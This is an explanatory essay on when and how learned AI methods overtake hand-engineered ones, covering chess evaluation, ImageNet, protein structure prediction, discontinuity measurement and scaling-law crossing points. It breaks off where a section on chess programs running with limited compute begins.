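# How fast learned methods replace hand-engineered ones across AI fields, and how to judge the next replacement

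## What counts as an engineered method, a learned method and a crossover

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that ordinarily take human thought, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or recognising a face. A program for any of these tasks needs knowledge about it. Researchers either write that knowledge down themselves, as rules and formulas, or write a general procedure that extracts it from examples or practice.

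Engineered methods came first. Symbolic AI was the dominant approach from the 1950s to the late 1980s, according to Manning's textbook chapter *What is deep learning?*. Its researchers hoped to reach human-level intelligence with a large enough set of handcrafted rules. One reason for its dominance, *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, is that limited memory, slow processors and a lack of large datasets left researchers little choice but to simplify the world by hand before a computer could reason about it.

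*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) recounts that in hand-built systems for analysing language, a linguist had to write every grammar rule and someone had to curate every dictionary entry, so the systems grew only as fast as people could work. Knowledge entered by hand could also lead to mistakes. Cyc, a famous attempt to enter everyday knowledge this way, misinterpreted a story about a man called Fred shaving in the morning. Its database held that people have no electrical parts, but it treated the electric razor Fred was holding as part of him, so it asked whether he was still a person while he was shaving. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe this case in the introduction to *Deep Learning* (2016) and conclude from such failures that AI systems need to acquire their own knowledge from data. Systems that learn from data have overtaken hand-written ones in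 many fields.

### What a pair of bishops is worth

Chess offers a small example of both kinds of method. Each player starts with two bishops, one confined to the light squares and one to the dark. A player who still has both when the opponent has lost one holds "the bishop pair". This is an advantage, and a chess program needs an estimate of its size.

A traditional program scores a position mainly by adding up the pieces, a sum that Chessprogramming wiki's *Material* describes as the most influential part of the evaluation. With the values that beginners learn, and the pawn as the unit, the sum looks like this:

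score = ΔP + 3ΔN + 3ΔB + 5ΔR + 9ΔQ + ½Δpair

Each Δ is White's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens minus Black's. The last term is 1 if only White has the bishop pair, −1 if only Black has it, and 0 otherwise. If White has two bishops, Black has a bishop and a knight, and all else is equal, the score is 3 − 3 + ½, or half a pawn in White's favour. A program that relies on this formula uses an **engineered method**, one in which people wrote the decisive knowledge, whether as rules, features, formulas or, as here, evaluation terms.

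A chess program that values the bishop pair at half a pawn is still an engineered method, even though the number comes from data, because a person drew the conclusion and typed it into the code. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman started with a database of about 925,000 games and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300, roughly master strength. He selected games where a given imbalance of material lasted at least three full moves, and compared the players' results with those expected from their ratings. He found that the bishop pair was worth half a pawn on average, and somewhat more once half the pawns were gone.

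A computer can do that step too. *Comments on piece values*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes a function that predicts the result of a game from the material on the board. Its parameters, the numbers a computer adjusts to make the predictions fit the data, are the piece values. When fitted to games between chess programs, the function gives the bishop pair a value of 0.46 of a pawn in the opening and middlegame and 0.63 in the endgame. The post also reports a fit to games by a version of the chess program Stockfish that looked ahead normally but evaluated positions at random. Although nothing in that program encoded the worth of a queen, the fit still put the pieces in the right order, with the queen at 5.09 pawns, the rook at 3.56, the bishop at 2.18 and the knight at 1.83. The only remaining human contribution is the list of things to count, which here included the bishop pair.

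AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, has no such list. It starts with the rules of chess and a neural network, a large function made of layers of simple units with adjustable connections, and it sets those connections by playing against itself. This makes it a **learned method**, meaning that its decisive knowledge comes from fitting parameters to data or to self-play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that many familiar chess concepts could be read off the network's internal activity, though usually not completely. Early in training, the network's judgement of a position tracked mainly material, and king safety and mobility came to matter only later. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) recovers piece values from the program's games that are close to those people had worked out, though nobody had given them to the program: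 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen.

A rough test is to ask how a programmer would make each program give bishops more weight. The programmer would edit a number in the traditional formula and would have to refit the fitted function to different games, while AlphaZero has no number to edit.

Most real systems fall between these cases, and even AlphaZero has the rules of the game built in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes this point about image recognition in *A Better Lesson* (2019). The standard tool was the convolutional network, which is designed on the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. An assumption like this is an **engineered prior**. Brooks adds that people also choose the network's architecture, assemble its training set and write the labels. He calls the claim that such a system succeeds without human knowledge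 "sleight of hand".

He is right about the labour. But if every human contribution made a method engineered, no method would count as learned, so the definitions include the word "decisive". A label records that a photograph shows a stop sign, but it doesn't contain a procedure for recognising one, which earlier researchers had to write. The boundary also depends on which methods are being compared. The Lichess function is a learned method compared with Kaufman's half pawn, but a largely engineered one compared with AlphaZero. This isn't a problem as long as anyone who claims that one method overtook another names both.

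### Search, statistics and learned features

People often describe the decline of hand-written knowledge as one event. It was at least three, and they did not happen together.

One was a shift from knowledge to **search**. A chess program searches by trying its possible moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, then evaluating the positions at the end. If each side always has 30 legal moves, looking four half-moves ahead means 30⁴, or 810,000, positions, and each further half-move multiplies the work by 30 unless the program can skip some lines. A program that looks far enough ahead can use a cruder evaluation, because the search itself can reveal dangers that would otherwise take a subtle rule to anticipate. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeply, with little help from learning.

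Search and learning both use computation to improve performance, but mostly at different times. Training compute is the computation used to set a system's parameters. Inference compute is the computation the finished system performs each time it produces an answer. Learning relies mainly on training compute and stores the results in the parameters, whereas a search program has to repeat most of its work at the next move. The two combine well, and AlphaZero plays at its superhuman level when its network guides a search.

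In a different change, fields moved from written rules to statistical learning on hand-made features. A feature is a piece of information about the case the system is given. Goodfellow and his co-authors give the example of a program that uses logistic regression, a simple formula with fitted weights, to advise on caesarean deliveries. The doctor examines the patient and enters a few facts, such as whether she has a uterine scar. The program has learned from past cases how much each fact matters, but it doesn't choose the facts. It would be useless if given an MRI scan instead, because a single pixel reveals almost nothing about how a birth will go.

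Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, made it possible to learn the features themselves. A wheel is a useful feature for finding cars in photographs, but it is hard to describe in terms of pixels because shadows, glare or a protruding fender can change how it looks. A deep network learns to detect edges from pixels, corners and contours from edges, and parts of objects from corners and contours. According to the same *Introduction*, an algorithm can find good features for a complex task in hours to months, while designing them by hand can take a research community decades.

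### Why one field can have three crossover dates

A **crossover** occurs when a learned method overtakes an engineered **incumbent**, the leading method, on a measure that both sides accept. The measure is often a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring them. Researchers compare a new method against a baseline, and a weak baseline can make a crossover appear to have happened years before it does.

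Even with a sound baseline, a crossover can be dated in more than one way. The **lead date** is when a learned method first beats the best incumbent on the agreed measure and keeps the lead. The **replacement date** is when the field's main systems stop using the engineered method for that job. Around or between these dates there may be a **hybrid phase**, when the leading systems combine learned and engineered parts for the same task.

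An invented example, machines that read handwritten postcodes, shows why the definitions matter. In 2003 a learned reader beats a ten-year-old set of rules, but the best current rules still beat the learned reader, so there is no crossover. In 2005 a manufacturer adds a learned digit recogniser to its hand-written rules, and the combination tops the benchmark. In 2008 a learned reader without hand-written rules overtakes the combination and stays ahead. Sorting offices have already paid for their machines, though, and the main manufacturers drop the rules only in 2013. Three well-informed people could say that learning took over in 2005, when the hybrid phase began, in 2008, the lead date, or in 2013, the replacement date. They could also disagree about whether the change took eight years, counted from the first hybrid, five years, counted from the lead date, or no time, judged only by which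 method tops the benchmark.

This applies beyond postcodes. Benchmarks usually measure only accuracy, while the people who run a system also care about the cost of replacing it and the inference compute it needs. A field that moves first to statistical methods and later to deep networks can have a full set of crossover dates for each move.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay, makes the best-known general argument about these changes. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have proved the most effective by a large margin, and he attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will never grow, and with fixed computing power,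 adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. When much more computation becomes available, the methods that can use it outperform the others.

He draws on four fields. In chess, a program using massive search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also won in Go some 20 years later, with learning by self-play now important alongside it. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, and deep learning has since relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT and kept only convolution and a few invariances.

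Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers try to build their knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. In the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He accepts that built-in knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice because time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers grow attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

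Different kinds of method won in Sutton's four cases. Search won at chess in 1997, and Sutton himself notes that learning played no big role, so chess was not a crossover to a learned method. Statistical methods won the DARPA speech recognition competition. Networks that learn their own features won in vision and in the later stage of speech recognition, and they won in Go together with search. Sutton also picked fields in which general methods had already won, so his cases cannot show how often such methods fail to displace hand-built knowledge.

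Readers have drawn conclusions from the essay that it doesn't make. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay, possibly through a misreading, and argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress. The essay's argument also doesn't count against specialised systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson and points out that a system that predicts how proteins fold still benefits from working only on proteins, even though the people building it may need to know less and less about them.

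Sutton's notion of human knowledge is in one respect broader than the definition of an engineered method, because it includes what a model learns from human writing. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel said that people have used the essay to justify scaling up large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots. Sutton left open whether such models are a case of the lesson. He said they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. Under the definition above, a language model is a learned method because fitting sets its parameters, so if Sutton is right about its successors, one learned method will overtake another. He also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70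 years.

Sutton's essay offers very little guidance on timing. He expects much more computation to become available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", which suggests a few years, yet he puts Go two decades behind chess and says the study of language changed "gradually over decades". He is no more definite about how abrupt the change is. "Breakthrough progress" sounds like a jump, but he describes the language case as slow. He is also unclear about what triggers a crossover. He writes that computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". That means could include a new algorithm, and his remarks on speech recognition mention huge training sets as well. If a field had enough computing power for ten years but lacked the necessary algorithm or data, nobody could have used the price of computation to predict when the crossover would come.

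## Dating a crossover and measuring the size of its jump: image recognition and protein structure

A lead date doesn't show how big the step was. A learned method might narrowly pass the incumbent after years of steady gains, or it might far outperform every earlier method as soon as it appears. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the step in years by calculating how long the old trend would have taken to reach the same level. AI Impacts, a research group interested in whether AI might advance suddenly, has applied the method to ships, bridges and explosives as well as to AI.

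### From a score to a number of years

It is best to choose the measure before looking at which method won, because almost any invention is a jump on some measure. AI Impacts lists eight things that a new cotton gin might change, from the cotton it cleans per minute in a laboratory to the number of workers it injures. The group avoids measures that someone could construct to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries from a particular shop to one researcher's street, over the period when her household discovered that the shop was the cheapest.

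The next step is to plot the incumbent's results and decide what shape the trend has. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential. For the speed of the trend it takes the average yearly progress between the first and last points of the chosen period. Once the lead date is known, the **discontinuity size** follows:

discontinuity size = (new score − last score) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last score

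Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero.

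AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "moderate" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It adds "robust" when the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of an established trend, which a researcher has to judge because it can't be calculated with the formula.

### ImageNet: three years of scores

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Each year it gave every team about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and scored their programs on other images. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so a program could name five objects and was counted right if the label was among them. The top-5 error is the share of images a program got wrong under this rule. The organisers also tried two other measures, one of which accepted only the program's first answer. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, according to *ImageNet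 Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

The lowest error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. The winning teams in those years trained classifiers on features that people had designed, so this comparison counts their methods as engineered. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network trained directly on the colour values of the pixels. Its error was 16.4%. The runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had 26.2%, and every other team in the contest's first three years had 25% or more. Luck with the test images can't explain the gap, since the organisers' 99.9% confidence intervals run from 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and from 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. Convolutional networks won again in 2013 and 2014, so the lead date is 2012.

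Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years. The best error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 between 2011 and 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend, which AI Impacts rounds to three.

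Percentage points are a questionable scale for errors, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. On a logarithmic scale, each halving of the error counts as the same amount of progress. A third scale uses the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of images a program classifies per mistake: 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012. AI Impacts finds both of these scales more plausible than raw error, and measures the jump as four years on the logarithmic scale and six on the reciprocal one. The table repeats the calculation from the winning scores. Its last column gives the 2010 error rate that would have made AlexNet a ten-year jump, with the other two scores unchanged.

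| Scale | Progress 2010–11 | Progress 2011–12 | Discontinuity | 2010 error needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of error | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years | 26.7% |
| Halvings of the error (logarithm) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 years | 26.9% |
| Images per mistake (reciprocal) | 0.330 | 2.222 | 5.7 years | 27.2% |

The choice of scale roughly doubles the jump, though it stays below ten years. The last column is more worrying, because with only two earlier contests, the "trend" is the difference between two numbers. Two is also the fewest earlier points that AI Impacts' method allows. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been one percentage point lower, AlexNet would have counted as a ten-year discontinuity on the reciprocal scale. The organisers also changed the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012, so some of the 2.4-point improvement from 2010 to 2011 may come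 from easier categories. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

A second reasonable baseline includes the 2012 runner-up, which used hand-designed features on the same test as AlexNet. The engineered trend then runs from 28.2% error in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, an average improvement of one point a year. Against this trend, AlexNet's 9.8-point lead is worth about ten years of progress on raw error, 13 on the logarithm of error and 17 on its reciprocal. However, the 2012 categories may have been harder. The Xerox team that won in 2011 with 25.8% managed only 27.1% in 2012, but Amsterdam's team improved from 31.0% to 29.6%, and both may have changed their methods.

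AI Impacts calculated its result correctly but from very little data, so the result is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance. The gap between learned and hand-engineered methods is much better established than its conversion into years. The gap also doesn't depend on the change of categories, because *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error of 18.9% on the 2010 test images, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner.

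AlexNet cut the best error rate by 36% in 2012, but the proportional cuts in 2014 and 2015 were larger. The 2013 winner lowered the error by 29%, to 11.7%, and the 2014 winner lowered it by 43%, to 6.7%. In 2015 it fell by 47%, to 3.57%, according to figures in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which put programs below the roughly 5% error of a trained person. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a period of faster progress than an isolated jump. The blogger srconstantin originally wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, but later withdrew the claim. Accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%, whereas the logarithm of the error improved roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from the break in 2012.

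A different task would also have given a different lead date. From 2013 the same contest asked programs to locate every object of 200 kinds. The winner that year, from Amsterdam, was a hybrid that relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results. Systems built around convolutional networks won the task in 2014. The crossover therefore came two years later for detection than for naming the object, even though the images largely came from the same collection.

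### CASP: a long plateau and two steps

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain was an open problem for half a century. In the early 1990s several groups reported successes that may have involved proteins whose structure they already knew. The CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has guarded against this since 1994. Every two years its organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures are not public, teams submit predicted structures, and assessors compare these with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

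The usual score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the model over the real structure, find the percentage of positions that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. A model with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would score 60. Roughly, a score of 20 is no better than random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

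Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were on the team of assessors in 2020, describe a near standstill from the fifth contest, in 2002, to the twelfth, in 2016 (*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, 2021). If a protein had a relative of known structure, predictors could use it as a template. Without one they had little to go on, and methods based on physics worked on some small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. On these hard targets, the best models scored around 40 before 2018 and over 60 in 2018. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the next-best models scored below 60.

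AlphaFold2's best-known score, a median of 92.4, covers both easy and hard proteins. Comparing it with the scores of 40 and 60, which cover only hard proteins, would exaggerate the jump.

The formula works poorly on this record because it divides the 2018 gain of about 20 points by a rate of progress close to zero. If scores on hard targets had been rising by half a point a year, the discontinuity would be 38 years. At a tenth of a point a year, it would be 198 years. Those rates are only illustrations, but they show that after a plateau the result depends almost entirely on how flat one assumes the plateau was.

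The choice of trend matters even more for 2020. Scores on hard targets rose by roughly another 20 points in two years, about the same pace as the ten points a year from 2016 to 2018. Measured against that trend, the most celebrated result in the field's history is a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts avoids this by accepting a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. Under that convention, the baseline for 2020 would still be largely the plateau, and the discontinuity could again be decades or centuries. Neither figure describes 2020 well, and for a record like this one, the gain in points and the years of standstill before it are more informative than a single number of years.

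There were two gains because learning entered in two steps. Both relied on a clue from evolution: if two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across related proteins, they probably touch. From about 2010, better statistics made these contacts much easier to find. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first use of deep learning to predict contacts to the 2012 contest. By 2018 the leading groups used convolutional networks to predict the distances between positions, and a separate procedure to turn those distances into a structure. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, a system of this kind, came top that year, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas and his co-authors call its performance "more incremental than transformational". AlphaFold2 instead trained a single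 network to go all the way from sequence to structure.

The lead date is therefore 2018 if the predicted distances count as the decisive knowledge, and 2020 if a learned method must also produce the structure. The earlier date fits the definition better, but it needs the caveat that the 2018 systems were hybrids.

People who followed the accuracy of predicted contacts would have had about a year's notice of the first jump but no warning of AlphaFold2. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that, among the most confident predictions for positions far apart in the chain, the best entrant was right 26.7% of the time in 2014 and 74.4% in 2018. Lupas and his co-authors date the main demonstration that deep learning could achieve this improvement to 2017, a year before the jump. In 2020 the best entrant was right 75.1% of the time, so contact accuracy had barely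 changed since 2018 even though the predicted structures had improved enormously.

Learned methods have kept the lead since. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that scores for single proteins hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, probably because most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as the experiments allow. The same contest has had no crossover for RNA, where the best deep learning methods were still no better than traditional ones on 42 targets in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect there are too few known RNA structures to learn from.

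### How common are large jumps?

ImageNet and CASP are famous because something dramatic seemed to happen there, so they can't show how often drama is to be expected. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on AI Impacts' survey of 37 technological trends (a later count in the same post makes it 38). Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, each worth more than a century of earlier progress:

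- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and the second
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

The survey found robust jumps in five more events, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to be strong evidence of a jump. AlexNet was one of the candidates, and the survey found no robust jump for it.

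People can read these results as a reason to expect sudden jumps in AI. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. The project left Grace thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because its researchers kept finding them where they had not been looking. Some would have been very hard to foresee. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and then the first nuclear weapons had around 4,500 times its power. Physicists had a theory that seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and then a new material superconducted at over 90. Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one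 such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but ImageNet after 2012 fits it well.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also supports the opposite reading, that most jumps disappear once somebody finds a precursor or a better measure. AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so the survey treats its frequency of jumps as a loose upper bound. Even so, several famous candidates did not qualify as jumps. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, and cotton gins were already improving fast before Eli Whitney's.

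Some of the jumps that did survive look more gradual when the challenger's earlier progress is included. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest liner. But aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could do 30 miles an hour, about the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Had that machine been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes gained speed gradually over sixteen years, but the Atlantic record showed those gains all at once because earlier aeroplanes lacked the range to cross. Grace thinks that people watching the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way.

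Fitting a different curve can have a similar effect. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fitted the earlier warships better. Jumps are also more common in some kinds of measure than in others. Sixteen trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. An image classifier's accuracy is closer to its purpose than a ship's length is, which is some reason to expect fewer jumps in accuracy.

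The second reading also has a weakness, because a precursor is much easier to identify after the event. In protein prediction, contact accuracy looked like the right thing to watch, but it helped with one step and not the next. The frequency of jumps doesn't settle the matter either. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of trend, but that rate is low partly because many of the trends covered centuries in which very little happened. AI benchmarks can go from poor scores to nearly perfect ones within a decade, so the jumps' 14% share of total progress is probably the more relevant figure. But that figure comes from a sample picked for its jumps, and the two AI trends in it, image recognition and chess, had no discontinuity of ten years or more. Using results up to about 2016, srconstantin concluded that deep learning caused a break in image and speech recognition but not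 in strategy games or most language tasks.

A plot of record scores follows whichever method is ahead, so it can bend or jump when a new method takes the lead, even if both methods have been improving smoothly. It helps to plot the new method's scores from when it was still losing, on an easier problem if necessary. The ImageNet contest has no such scores for deep networks, which first entered in 2012. Earlier scores do exist for handwritten digits, where, according to srconstantin, convolutional networks were already the best method in 1998, with error rates of 0.7% to 0.8%. Those scores were good evidence that the method worked, but nobody could have predicted from them that it would take another 14 years to win on photographs.

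## Fitting performance against compute to find where two methods cross

A plot of scores by year mixes two rates: how much a method improves with more compute, and how fast researchers increase that compute. Plotting error against compute instead of year separates them. If researchers plot both methods this way while the learned one is still behind, they can calculate how much compute it needs to catch up, then estimate a date from how fast compute budgets are growing.

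### The crossing formula

In many kinds of neural network, error falls roughly as a power of the compute, C:

error = b × C^(−a)

The coefficient b is the error at one unit of compute. The **scaling exponent** a determines how fast the error falls, because each doubling of compute multiplies the error by 2^(−a). Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log(b) − a × log(C), which is a straight line. Researchers therefore train models at several compute budgets, keep the lowest error at each, and fit a line on logarithmic axes. An engineered method may not follow a power law, but a small exponent reasonably approximates the plateau Sutton describes.

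Two such curves cross where the errors are equal:

b_engineered × C^(−a_engineered) = b_learned × C^(−a_learned)

C^(a_learned − a_engineered) = b_learned / b_engineered

C* = (b_learned / b_engineered)^(1 / (a_learned − a_engineered))

Suppose the engineered method has b = 0.5 and a = 0.05, and the learned method has b = 2 and a = 0.15. (The error here is something like the average size of a mistake, so it can exceed 1.) The learned method starts with four times the error, but each doubling of compute cuts its error by 10%, against 3.4% for the engineered method. The curves cross at C* = 4^(1/0.1) = 4^10, or about a million units, which is 20 doublings from the start. Both errors are then 0.25.

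Small changes to the inputs move the crossing a long way:

| Change to the example | Doublings before the curves cross | Error at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.25 |
| Learned exponent of 0.13 | 25 | 0.21 |
| Learned exponent of 0.17 | 16.7 | 0.28 |
| Incumbent's b halved to 0.25 | 30 | 0.09 |

Lowering the exponent from 0.15 to 0.13 delays the crossing by ten years if budgets double every two years, and by two and a half years if they double every six months.

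An efficiency gain also moves the crossing further when it goes to the learned method. If a new technique lets the learned method reach any given error with a quarter of the compute, the crossing comes three doublings sooner. The same gain for the engineered method delays the crossing by only one doubling, because extra compute does little to reduce error when the curve is flat. To delay the crossing by the ten extra doublings in the last row, the engineered method's developers would need an improvement equivalent to a millionfold increase in compute.

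### Smooth curves, sudden records

The gap between the two methods changes gradually around the crossing. The learned method's error is 15% higher than the incumbent's two doublings of compute before the crossing and 13% lower two doublings after it. The learned method needs ten doublings past C* to reach half the incumbent's error. If everyone's compute doubles once a year, the record error falls by 3.4% a year before the crossing and by 10% a year afterwards, so a plot of record error over time gets steeper at the crossing but doesn't jump.

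Suppose both methods have had 15 doublings of compute, and the incumbent leads with an error of 0.297. Over the next year, the learned method's developers raise their compute a thousandfold, perhaps because they have learned to use graphics processors, while the incumbent's developers add none. That takes the learned method from 15 doublings to 25 and halves the record error to 0.149. At the old rate, this would have taken 20 years. AI Impacts' formula, applied to the logarithm of the error, gives a discontinuity of 19 years, though neither curve has a break. The incumbent would have reached 0.210 with the same extra compute, so much of the apparent leap comes from the added compute.

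Real curves usually level off, for example because some of the test labels are wrong. Adding an error floor f for each method gives error = f + b × C^(−a). With enough compute, the method with the lower floor has the lower error, however high its error was at the start. If the learned method in the example has a floor of 0.05 and the engineered one has none, the learned method takes the lead after about 24 doublings of compute and loses it after about 65. With a floor of 0.1, the learned method never leads, and it comes closest after about 36 doublings, when its error is 0.148 and the engineered method's is 0.144.

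An error floor is hard to spot early. After ten doublings of compute, a floor of 0.05 raises the learned method's error by only 7%, which could easily be mistaken for a slightly worse coefficient. Even without floors, the curves never cross if their exponents are equal, because a method with four times the other's error will have four times the error at every level of compute.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

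After convolutional networks won ImageNet, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried a method with fewer built-in assumptions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, they cut pictures into square patches and fed them to a transformer, the kind of network used for language, as if the patches were words. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first, whereas a transformer can relate any patch to any other from its first layer and has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. Both methods are learned, so the comparison is about an engineered prior, but the same formula applies.

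The researchers trained transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT, Google's labelled collection, and on all 303 million of its images. At 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network requiring similar compute, but it did better from 90 million upwards. The curves crossed somewhere between those two sizes, as they do in machine translation when the training text grows.

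Comparing the methods by compute gives a different result. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained seven convolutional networks and six transformers on JFT, where data was not the bottleneck. Averaged over five test sets, the transformers needed two to four times less compute for the same accuracy. At the smallest amount of compute tested, the transformer's ImageNet error was 19.3%, against 22.5% for a convolutional network trained with nearly the same compute. Fitting power laws to the published ImageNet errors gives exponents of about 0.11 for the transformers and 0.13 for the convolutional networks. If those trends continued, the convolutional networks would catch up at about six times the compute of the largest run, but with so few points, the 0.02 difference between the exponents may be noise.

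The transformers' lead depended on which labels were used for scoring. On a cleaned-up version of the ImageNet labels, a convolutional network trained with 563 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations) scored 89.7%, while a transformer trained with 783 exaFLOPs scored 89.4%. Hybrids with a convolutional front end beat pure transformers when training compute was small, but the two designs tied at 87.12% on the ordinary labels at around 1,600 exaFLOPs.

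The convolutional networks in this comparison were ResNets, a design several years old. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that a modernised convolutional network matched or beat transformers of similar size after training on a large image collection. Smith, Brock and colleagues tested convolutional networks with far more compute in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained NFNet, a convolutional design published at about the same time as the vision transformer, on roughly four billion images without changing its architecture. It reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They estimate that a transformer with 90.2% accuracy would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips, and another with 90.3% would have needed 130,000.

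This comparison isn't perfectly even either. NFNet was tuned for those chips and runs less well on others, the transformers were trained on a slightly smaller collection, and Smith and colleagues estimated training compute by eye from typical running speeds. Still, their result makes it hard to attribute the transformers' earlier advantage to a better exponent. That advantage looks more like a difference in b that came from comparing a new design with an old one.

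The transformers' b also kept changing. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) describes a way of training on images of mixed sizes that used a quarter of the compute to match the best ordinary vision transformer in its comparison. The hybrid in *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolution with the transformer's attention mechanism, matched the largest transformer of 2020 after training on a collection 23 times smaller. The convolutional prior evidently helped a lot when images were scarce and very little when there were billions. For well-tuned networks, it is more accurate to say that the transformers caught up than that the two methods crossed.

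### Chess programs on slow computers

Anyone can compare existing chess programs at almost any level of compute by limiting their time per move. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the blogger hippke, does this with Stockfish 8, which combines deep search with a hand-written evaluation. The comparison counts inference compute and excludes the compute used for training. It measures playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

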